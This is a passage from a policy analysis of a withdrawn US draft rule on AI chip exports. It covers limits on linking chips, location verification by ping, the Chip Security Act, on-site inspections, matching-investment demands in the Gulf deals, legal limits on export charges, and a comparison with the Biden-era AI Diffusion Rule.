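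A limit on linking restricts everyday use much less, because separate groups of chips can each run a copy of the model, and a question and its answer are usually only a few kilobytes of text. Everyday use still needs some links, because a model too big for one GPU's memory has to be spread over several, which exchange data for every word they produce. If the draft's software had blocked all links, it would have disabled the main feature of a GB300 rack and made the largest models impractical to run. The condition makes more sense if it allowed links within an exempt installation and blocked links to chips outside it.

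On that reading, the software would have prevented a buyer from combining many exempt installations, but a single one could still have trained a model that the European Union's AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The Act applies that presumption to general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 operations. A thousand GB300s have a combined peak of 5 × 10^18 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

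### What could enforce a limit on linking

The simplest arrangement would have been for the buyer to promise to install and run the software. It would also have been the weakest, because the buyer controls the computers the software runs on.

Firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip's basic functions, is harder to change. The manufacturer can sign it with a digital key, so that the chip loads only versions with a valid signature. Signed firmware could limit how many chips a GPU exchanges data with, or list the ones it may work with. This protection depends on the manufacturer keeping the key secret and leaving no serious flaws in the code.

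A signed software license goes further, because the chip needs continuing permission to run. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue a digital file stating how many chips may work together and until when. A chip without a current file would slow down or stop. This would give the issuer strong control over the buyer, but a technical fault or a political dispute could also shut down a lawful data center.

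Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, favors this type of control. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described his plan for a bill directing regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting. A chip would have to pass a license check before it could connect.

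The limit could also be built into the network. Switches and network cards could be set to connect only chips on an approved list, or the manufacturer could build a version of the chip with fast links inside the rack and slow ones outside it. A physical limit is difficult to undo, even for a buyer that later obtains a license for a larger cluster. All these methods become less useful as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

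### What the exporter could have monitored

The least intrusive form of monitoring would have been a periodic report in which the buyer listed its chips by serial number. A far more intrusive form would have been a continuous feed showing how busy each chip was, which other chips it exchanged data with and who was renting it. A list of serial numbers or locations cannot show whether the chips in a building are linked, so the exporter would have needed data on the connections between chips to check the condition on clusters.

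Nvidia already has software that could supply part of this information. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centers. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is a service for customers, so an exporter that relied on it would still have needed the customer to install it and share the results.

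A stronger method, ping-based location verification, does not rely on the customer's account. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. The landmark measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

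Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers of the city, because the signal has to travel both ways. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software alone could probably verify the location of AI chips in the near future, at fairly low cost. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and export control officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in.

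*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was more cautious. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concluded that the method would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its significant shortcomings had received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who wrote the report, thought the best option was a central ping system, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads.

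They also said that a single body should know where each chip is meant to be, even after it has changed hands several times, and that a third party certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The reported draft assigned monitoring to the exporter. That would have been convenient, because the exporter knows the product and its first buyer. But an exporter that wants repeat orders has a reason not to monitor closely, and it may lose track of chips that its customer resells.

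A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Later work by CSET makes the article's conclusion that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" harder to accept. But the example still holds, and it explains why officials might have asked about a buyer's business model as well as the location of its chips.

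### The Chip Security Act

While Commerce was working on the draft, Congress was considering a separate bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require checks on exported chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, less than two weeks after Commerce withdrew the draft. *Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

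The committee's text would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. One year is plausible for at least some methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report Avellar co-wrote for IAPS, sets out a range of checks that could be in place in about that time.

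The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from that July, listed on-site audits, ping-based checks and certifications by American companies among the acceptable mechanisms, so the bill does not necessarily require a tracker on every chip. A company could use certification only if it or its parent was headquartered in the United States and it kept continuous, secure control of the chips. An American cloud company with a data center in Norway might therefore have avoided both pings and audits, but a British competitor there could not.

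Industry has disputed whether the tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reported that nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. His claim is consistent with research by IAPS and CSET, which both found the basic method feasible.

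The bill's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Support grew in November, after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

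On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three export control bills to the defense package. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act was probably one of the three, because it had been in the same group of bills since July. Congress had not yet passed the package, however. The head of an advocacy group, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65 percent.

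Commerce could have imposed the draft's conditions without the act, because BIS can already attach conditions to a license or a license exception. The act would oblige the department to require some form of verification, whatever the administration preferred.

### Visits by US officials

BIS already sends officials to foreign buyers for what it calls end-use checks. Before it grants a license, it may check that the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, it may check that the buyer has the goods at the approved place and is using them as promised. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make many of these visits, and agents travel from the United States for others.

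American officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so they need the company's consent and at least the tolerance of the host government. Some governments want to be closely involved; in China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. A host country may also have to settle whether a data center can show its records to foreign officials without breaking local privacy or secrecy laws. The government-to-government assurances in the draft could have dealt with such questions in advance, though the press did not report that they would.

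BIS cannot force a government to allow a visit, but it can restrict exports to the company it wanted to check. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies that it has been unable to check, and exporters cannot use license exceptions to supply them. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of starting the process of adding a company to this list if the company's government had prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move to put the company on the Entity List, which carries much stricter license requirements. If the draft's exemption had been a license exception, a small buyer could have lost it because its government refused to let officials in.

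Counting every chip at a large site would be slow, since 150,000 GB300s fill more than 2,000 racks. Inspectors could check a random sample instead. If 1 percent of the racks did not match the buyer's records, a check of 100 racks would have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one mismatch. If 5 percent did not match, the chance would exceed 99 percent. A sample is therefore good at detecting large losses but less reliable for small ones, and it shows only what is at the site on the day of the visit.

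Reporters did not say how much notice buyers would have received before visits under the draft rule. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the "periodic" audits in that bill need not be random or unannounced, so a site could prepare for them. Unannounced visits under the draft rule would have been more informative, but they would also have required more of the host government.

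### Privacy, security and trust

The Fudan analysts argued that a company renting out computing power might not get chips if it refused to disclose its customers, and might lose their trust if it disclosed them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is largely convincing for location checks, since the landmark needs only the chip's identity and response time. But the argument does not cover other requirements the draft might have included, such as making buyers disclose how they did business and exporters monitor how small buyers connected their chips.

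Another worry is that any control built into a chip might give attackers a way in. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety answers that the Chip Security Act does not require such features, because its text says it should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that "in theory" the secretary would also have to ensure that the mechanisms did not create exploitable weaknesses.

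The same defense would not work for the draft's anti-clustering software, which was meant to stop chips from connecting in ways they otherwise could. The draft went further than the bill in this respect. A security flaw in a location check might reveal where a chip is, but a flaw in software that controls connections could let an attacker disrupt the data center.

Objections about sovereignty are harder to resolve with better engineering. The Fudan analysts wrote that the United States would increasingly have treated data centers in European and Southeast Asian countries as an "enclave". That is an exaggeration if the visits were occasional and the host government had agreed to them. But a government that pays for a national data center to depend less on foreign powers might reasonably object to foreign inspectors, even those from a friendly country. Leaving the checks to an independent auditor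 could make them more acceptable.

Monitoring might also drive buyers to Chinese chips. The Center for AI Safety argues the opposite, that verifying chips' locations would let BIS safely approve more sales. Without verification, the center says, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which raises demand for Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The argument depends on the government relaxing its license requirements in return for better monitoring. The draft reportedly offered that exchange only to installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. Larger buyers might have had to open their data centers to inspectors and would still have needed a license.

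## What would the largest buyers have had to invest?

If one company wanted to own more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the draft would have made its license depend on matching investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the draft set no ratio between the investment and the purchase. Officials would therefore have had to negotiate the sum, which could have been anything from a token amount to more than the price of the chips. Alper and Nellis expected this to give the administration "ample leverage" as it decided how many chips each country would get.

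It is also unclear who would have had to invest. Alper and Nellis wrote of "foreign nations", while Tom's Hardware said the companies operating the clusters would have to. Press accounts also differ on whether security guarantees could have replaced the investment. Commerce said it was discussing how to formalize its approach in the Gulf, so the deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best evidence of what it intended.

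### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The two governments signed an AI agreement in May, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Under it, the Emirates promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the Emirates, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

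In return, the United States would support a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* also promised to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The funds evidently wanted to invest there anyway, but some companies that need chips may not.

Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg story. At one point before Trump's trip, the plan had been for about 100,000 a year. Some officials felt the United States had not received enough in return for the increase, particularly on issues related to China.

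Press reports called the investment term "dollar-for-dollar" but differed on what the Emirates had to match. Bloomberg reported that it was the value of the chips they received. Tom's Hardware reported that it was all their domestic spending on AI infrastructure, which would include buildings and power supply. The White House compared the data centers by size and computing power and gave no dollar ratio.

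Commerce used the licenses to hold the Emirates to their promise to invest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay* reported in October 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Lutnick wanted the Emirates to finalize their investments before he approved Nvidia's licenses. The delay frustrated Huang and several administration officials.

The first licenses came nearly five months after the agreement. A US official told Bloomberg that the Emirates had by then made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. The licenses covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, all for American companies operating in the Emirates, such as Oracle. Microsoft also received licenses that September, under "stringent" safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

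The Emirates therefore had to plan investments before American companies could ship chips to their own data centers in the country. If the draft rule had worked the same way, a host government could have owed an investment for chips it would neither own nor use.

### The agreements with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia made its own pledge of $600 billion in May 2025. It included a plan by the Saudi company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). In November the crown prince raised the total to almost $1 trillion, and the two governments signed a memorandum on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes the memorandum as giving the kingdom access to American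 systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence.

Neither announcement gives a ratio of investment to chips. Tom's Hardware applied the dollar-for-dollar term to both countries, but Bloomberg's more detailed account connects it only with the Emirates. Humain planned to expand into American data centers while building at home, according to an Agence France-Presse story on SpaceDaily. That plan resembles matching investment, though Humain may also have had commercial reasons for it.

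Both countries' pledges are so large that they are hard to use as a measure. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, so $1.4 trillion over ten years would mean investing four times that amount every year. The Emirates had not broken the pledge down into specific projects when Commerce issued the first licenses. Without that breakdown, a government can count almost any investment it was already planning towards its pledge, and Washington can almost always say the pledge is unfulfilled.

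### The approvals of November 2025

On November 19, 2025, Commerce approved sales to G42 and Humain themselves, allowing each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, for a total of 70,000. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department wrote that "both companies" could buy up to 35,000, which might mean a shared limit, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, and Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, both reported for Bloomberg that the limit applied to each company.

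These purchases were far below the draft's threshold of 200,000. But Humain hoped to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, and the Emirates planned for 500,000 chips a year. So the Gulf states were among the foreign buyers most likely to reach the top level, and they had already promised to invest.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. Hawkins's sources said the agreements between the governments included terms against diversion, but would not give the specific conditions for the two companies. G42 had earlier promised to divest from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and Humain had publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. In the Saudi negotiations, the United States prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centers, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. The two sides also discussed where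 to store the chips, who could access them and which network they would join.

G42 is also testing a system that tracks the work done on its American chips and lets US partners check in real time who is using them, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A senior State Department official called it voluntary. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the Emirati ambassador confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

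### What 200,000 chips would cost

Newsio's *U.S. Greenlights AI Chip Exports to Gulf Tech Giants* (2025), a reprinted CNBC story, valued 35,000 of the chips at an estimated $1 billion, or about $28,600 each. A Saudi loan provides a rough check. In November 2026 the kingdom's infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs with a load of about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported Humain's estimate that 84 megawatts would support about 27,000 GPUs. At that rate, 25 megawatts would support about 8,000 GPUs, so the loan would provide up to about $36,500 for each. The two figures are reasonably close, though the second is based on a loan limit rather than a price, and the loan may also have to pay for servers and cables.

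At $28,600 each, 200,000 GB300s would cost $5.7 billion. They would need a site of about 450 megawatts, based on the power figures for Nscale's projects. If the land, building, power equipment, cooling and network cost $15 million per megawatt, they would add about $6.8 billion and bring the total to $12.5 billion.

The table shows how much the buyer would have to invest in the United States at two possible ratios. At 1:1, it would invest one dollar for every dollar counted abroad, and at 1:4, one dollar for every four.

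| Spending that counts | Amount | Owed at 1:1 | Owed at 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Chips and data center | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $3.1 billion |

The estimated cost of the whole project depends heavily on the assumed cost of construction. It would be $10.2 billion at $10 million per megawatt and $14.7 billion at $20 million. The choice of what to count matters about as much. At the same 1:1 ratio, a buyer would have to invest more than twice as much if the data center counted as well as the chips.

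If the obligation covered the whole purchase once a buyer passed 200,000 chips, buyers would also have had a strong reason to stay just below that number. The next thousand chips, worth about $29 million, would have triggered an investment of at least $1.4 billion in this example. Officials could have avoided this jump by counting only the chips above 200,000. Press reports do not show which method the draft used.

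### Would the rule have doubled buyers' costs?

In the example, the buyer's total spending doubles only if the ratio is 1:1 and the required investment is based on the cost of the whole project. If it is based on the cost of the chips alone, spending rises by 46 percent at 1:1 and by 11 percent at 1:4. Tom's Hardware wrote that the requirement would have made large clusters effectively twice as expensive for foreign buyers. That would be true only if Commerce applied the strictest version of the Emirati terms to everyone, and the draft reportedly contained no ratio.

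Even at its strictest, the requirement would have doubled the buyer's outlay rather than its cost. The buyer would own something in exchange for the second $12.5 billion, such as a data center that it could rent out or a share in one. What it loses each year is roughly

sum invested × (cost of capital − return on the investment).

If the buyer raises the $12.5 billion at 10 percent a year and earns 7 percent on it, the requirement costs $375 million a year. Over five years that comes to about $1.9 billion, or 15 percent of the price of the foreign project. If the investment also earns 10 percent, the requirement costs nothing. The buyer's costs would double only if it lost the entire investment.

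For some buyers, the American investment might even be the more profitable of the two. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, a July 2026 commentary, drew on a model of data center economics that two of its authors had published. Before the war with Iran, developers in the Emirates took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The commentary assumed that the war would delay construction by six months, raise non-IT building costs by 10 percent and require insurance costing 0.5 percent of the capital each year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States.

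A buyer that was already building in America might not have had to invest anything extra. For example, Nscale's contract with Microsoft puts more GB300s in Texas than at its three European sites combined. The contract was too small for the draft's top level, but it would have met a one-to-one matching requirement based on computing capacity if officials had counted existing projects.

The requirement would have been much harder on a company with no American business and limited credit. Such a company might be able to finance one $12.5 billion project but not two, however good the expected return, so a matching requirement would have worked more like a ban than a surcharge. A government building a national data center with public money would have had to explain to its taxpayers why it was also paying for one in the United States.

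### Arguments for and against matching

Supporters of matching want to keep computing capacity and money in the United States. If every large cluster abroad comes with an equally large one in America, exports reduce the American share of computing capacity less. Brett McGurk, a former National Security Council official who now advises Cisco, has praised Gulf partners for being willing to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American construction. Cisco is a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, so he is not neutral, but the Gulf states do have a lot of capital to invest.

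Foreign investment helps only if a lack of money is limiting American data center construction. In July 2026 Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that easier sales to the Emirates would worsen an already extreme shortage of AI chips in the United States (Eastland and King, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*). In a shortage, a foreign investor with another $5.7 billion has to compete with everyone else for chips, and the 200,000 exported chips are still unavailable to American buyers. The White House's version of the Emirati promise addresses this somewhat better than a match in dollars, because it requires American data centers at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. Even then, supplying chips to the new American site might leave fewer for other American customers.

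Matching might also improve security indirectly, because a company with billions of dollars in American assets has more to lose if the US government catches it passing chips to China. That would be a reason to ask for investments from buyers with doubtful connections, but a weak reason to ask for them from a Norwegian or Japanese company.

For allies, the condition would have worked much like a tax on large data centers. It would also have mixed the question of whether a buyer can protect its chips with the separate question of whether it invests in the United States. Investing there does not make a buyer better at protecting chips, and there is little security reason to require investment from a buyer that can protect them. Analysts at Fudan University called matching investment "a new form of conditional exchange", with capital flowing back to the United States in return for chips. They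 also wrote that the United States would capture the "rents", but that is an overstatement if the foreign investor keeps the profits.

The Emirati deal shows how bargaining over investment can get in the way of security. Some US officials thought the May agreement lacked detailed enough security conditions for so many chips, yet the reported reason for withholding licenses that autumn was unfinished investment plans. According to Just Security, before the November approvals, the Emirates' national security adviser, who chairs G42, had paid half a billion dollars for part of a cryptocurrency business started by relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy. This does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals. But when officials negotiate each investment privately and without a fixed ratio, outsiders cannot check whether a buyer got its chips on the same terms as others.

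A promise to invest is also hard to enforce once the chips have been delivered. In July 2026 Commerce allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to buy AI chips without a license. The Emirates reaffirmed their commitment to "matching investments" at the same time, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). But Commerce gave up most of the individual licenses it had used to enforce that commitment.

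### Can the government charge for permission to export?

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. A cash payment to Commerce in return for a license would probably violate this ban. Matching investment is harder to classify, because the buyer pays a builder or another company and keeps the asset. A critic could argue that a compulsory payment is still a charge, even if the government doesn't receive it.

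In the act, Congress also declared that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary to protect national security, advance foreign policy or meet international obligations. Raising investment is not one of those purposes. But Congress tied national security to American technological leadership, so Commerce could have argued that more data centers at home served the act's purpose.

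The Constitution prohibits any tax or duty on goods exported from a US state, and the Supreme Court has read the ban broadly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the court struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it rejected a harbor charge on exporters because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on their use of the harbor. By that standard, paying the Treasury a fixed percentage of a chip's price looks like a tax, while an investment that brings the Treasury no revenue looks less like one.

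The ban on export taxes might not have covered many of the sales regulated by the draft. It applies to goods exported from an American state, and a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Norwegian data center never enters one. The United States can require a license for that shipment under the foreign direct product rule, but the buyer would struggle to argue that a condition on the license is an export tax.

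The administration appears to have found a way to collect money on chip sales to China without openly taxing exports. It charges the 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. Pillsbury notes that the president ruled out drawback, the refund an importer can normally claim when it re-exports goods. The Constitution allows duties on imports, but since nearly every domestic use is exempt, an importer could argue that this is really an export tax collected at import. Pillsbury also says importers may be able to bring chips in for testing under a temporary bond without paying the tariff.

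Commerce could not easily have used the same method for the draft, because chips for Europe or Asia do not have to pass through the United States. A January 2026 agreement with Taiwan offers another model. While a Taiwanese company is building semiconductor capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the semiconductor tariffs. For completed projects, the limit is 1.5 times the new capacity. Unlike the draft, the agreement has published ratios and lets companies that do not invest keep trading if they pay the tariff.

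The matching investment condition would have been hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although a company could still claim that a condition was unconstitutional. The most likely challenger would have been a chipmaker such as Nvidia, which depends on Commerce for its other licenses and might have preferred not to sue.

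Commerce could also have sought investment without writing it into a regulation. The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the Export Control Reform Act as its legal basis but contains no investment ratio. The promise to match investments is in the separate framework between the US and UAE governments. This gives a court less to strike down than the draft, which would have made investment a condition in a regulation covering buyers worldwide.

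## How did the draft differ from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule and the draft both started from a worldwide license requirement for AI chips but relaxed it differently. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries and capped sales to most other countries. The draft reportedly had no exemption for allies. Its conditions became stricter as orders grew, but no outlet reported a cap.

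### What the AI Diffusion Rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Its earlier chip controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other adversaries, while the new rule covered large numbers of chips going to everyone else. BIS argued in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that sending advanced models abroad, or the chips to make them, always carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a trusted company in an allied country. But it also wanted other countries to benefit from AI, and it expected American developers to need foreign data centers to stay ahead.

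BIS therefore tried to control where companies built the largest clusters and stored the most advanced models. It put no new restrictions on using those models over the internet, so a hospital in Brazil could still have used an American model running in Texas.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Diffusion Rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He also told reporters that he did not want this capacity to move offshore as chip and battery production had, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The draft's investment condition had a similar purpose but worked very differently.

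### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and 18 allies: ten members of the European Union, including France and Germany, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could receive any number of chips without a license if both its data center and its ultimate parent company were in this group.

The buyer had to sign a one-time certification that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send this certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 4,200 GB300s.

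BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. All remaining countries fell in between, including India, the Gulf states and most EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

A buyer in this middle group could buy a small number of chips under a license exception, apply for a license that counted against its country's cap, or become an approved data center operator with its own separate limit. The rule set these limits in TPP, which the table converts to chip counts at 15,832 TPP for an H100 and 60,000 for a GB300.

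| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2026 | 1.9 billion | 119,900 | 31,650 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 84,400 |

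The exception for small orders covered only direct sales from the exporter, not sales through distributors. The Biden administration said the exception would cover the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. That is plausible, since few organizations buy more than 1,700 H100s in a year. However, a few very large buyers account for much of the computing power sold.

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have reviewed license applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, and refused them afterwards. The cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and all buyers without operator status shared it. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list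 of governments that had done so was empty when BIS published the rule.

*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that every country in the middle group had the same cap. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Malta, with about half a million.

The cap would also have become tighter as chips improved. The White House described it as 50,000 advanced GPUs, but it would have allowed only 13,200 GB300s. Those GB300s would have provided about a third less 8-bit computing power than 50,000 H100s, because the cap was measured in TPP, which counts the GB300's faster 4-bit speed.

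In Portugal, for example, Nscale plans to install 12,600 GB300s at Sines, with a combined TPP of 756 million. Under an ordinary license, that one data center would have used 96 percent of the country's three-year cap.

### Approved data center operators

Companies could avoid the country caps by becoming validated end users, which were data center operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance. Chips sent to these operators did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

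To qualify, an operator had to pass an intensive review and meet federal data security standards and rules on its ownership, staff and suppliers. It then had to report its chip installations to BIS twice a year, accept possible audits and follow US restrictions on investing abroad. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. That requirement would have addressed some of the uncertainty about ownership in accounts of the draft.

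One of the two kinds of status BIS created, national operator, was open to applications from any company headquartered outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS scheduled the operator's limit in each country to rise every quarter until the start of 2027, aiming to keep it about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. The limit for late 2026 was 4.3 billion TPP, close to the 4.4 billion of xAI's Colossus fleet in June 2025. By this measure, BIS's forecast was reasonable, if slightly strict.

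Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get universal status. A universal operator could build in most of the world under a single authorization, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. Nscale might just have qualified to build at Sines under these limits. If it owned only the chips in its Microsoft contract, Portugal's share would have been 6.6 percent.

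The AI Diffusion Rule also required American universal operators to keep at least one unit of computing power in the United States for every unit abroad, a ratio much like the one the Emirates later accepted for their data centers. This requirement was a form of matching, but it applied to American companies' data centers, not to foreign buyers' money.

The 7 percent limit favored very large companies, because an operator that wanted 50,000 GB300s in India would have needed the equivalent of about 714,000 worldwide. This helps explain why Alper and Nellis described the rule as an attempt to route most purchases through a few American cloud companies.

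### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of model weights, which the earlier chip rules had not. It required a license to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. About 6,400 GB300s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed could perform that many operations in 90 days.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to buyers from outside the United States and the 18 allies, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights could instantly send it anywhere in the world. American and allied companies could still store their models in most countries without a license if the data center met certain security conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had produced on chips subject to US rules.

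The control exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models.

Alper and Nellis found nothing about model weights in the draft they saw, while Bloomberg reported that individual licenses would address them. Both accounts could be right, because a regulation can omit weights while officials attach conditions about them to each chip license. The January 2026 rule on China had already set conditions on sharing weights.

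Conditions in chip licenses would not have covered every export of model weights, however. If an American company trained a model in Texas and copied it to a foreign data center that already had its chips, the government would have had no new chip license in which to set conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule had a control that covered this case, but a full repeal would have removed it. The draft was therefore probably looser than the Diffusion Rule on model weights.

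### Why industry opposed the AI Diffusion Rule

Before BIS published the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association said the government should not rush such a large change during a presidential transition without meaningful input from companies, Fortune (2025) reported. After publication, the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, complained that BIS had apparently worked outside standard rulemaking procedures.

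Officials replied that they had spent eight months on the rule and had taken companies' views into account. They did not want to wait because they estimated that American models were only 6 to 18 months ahead of China's, and they feared that a delay would let buyers stockpile chips, as Huawei had done before earlier controls. BIS did allow 120 days for comments before most of the requirements applied. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she fully expected the next administration to make changes as a result.

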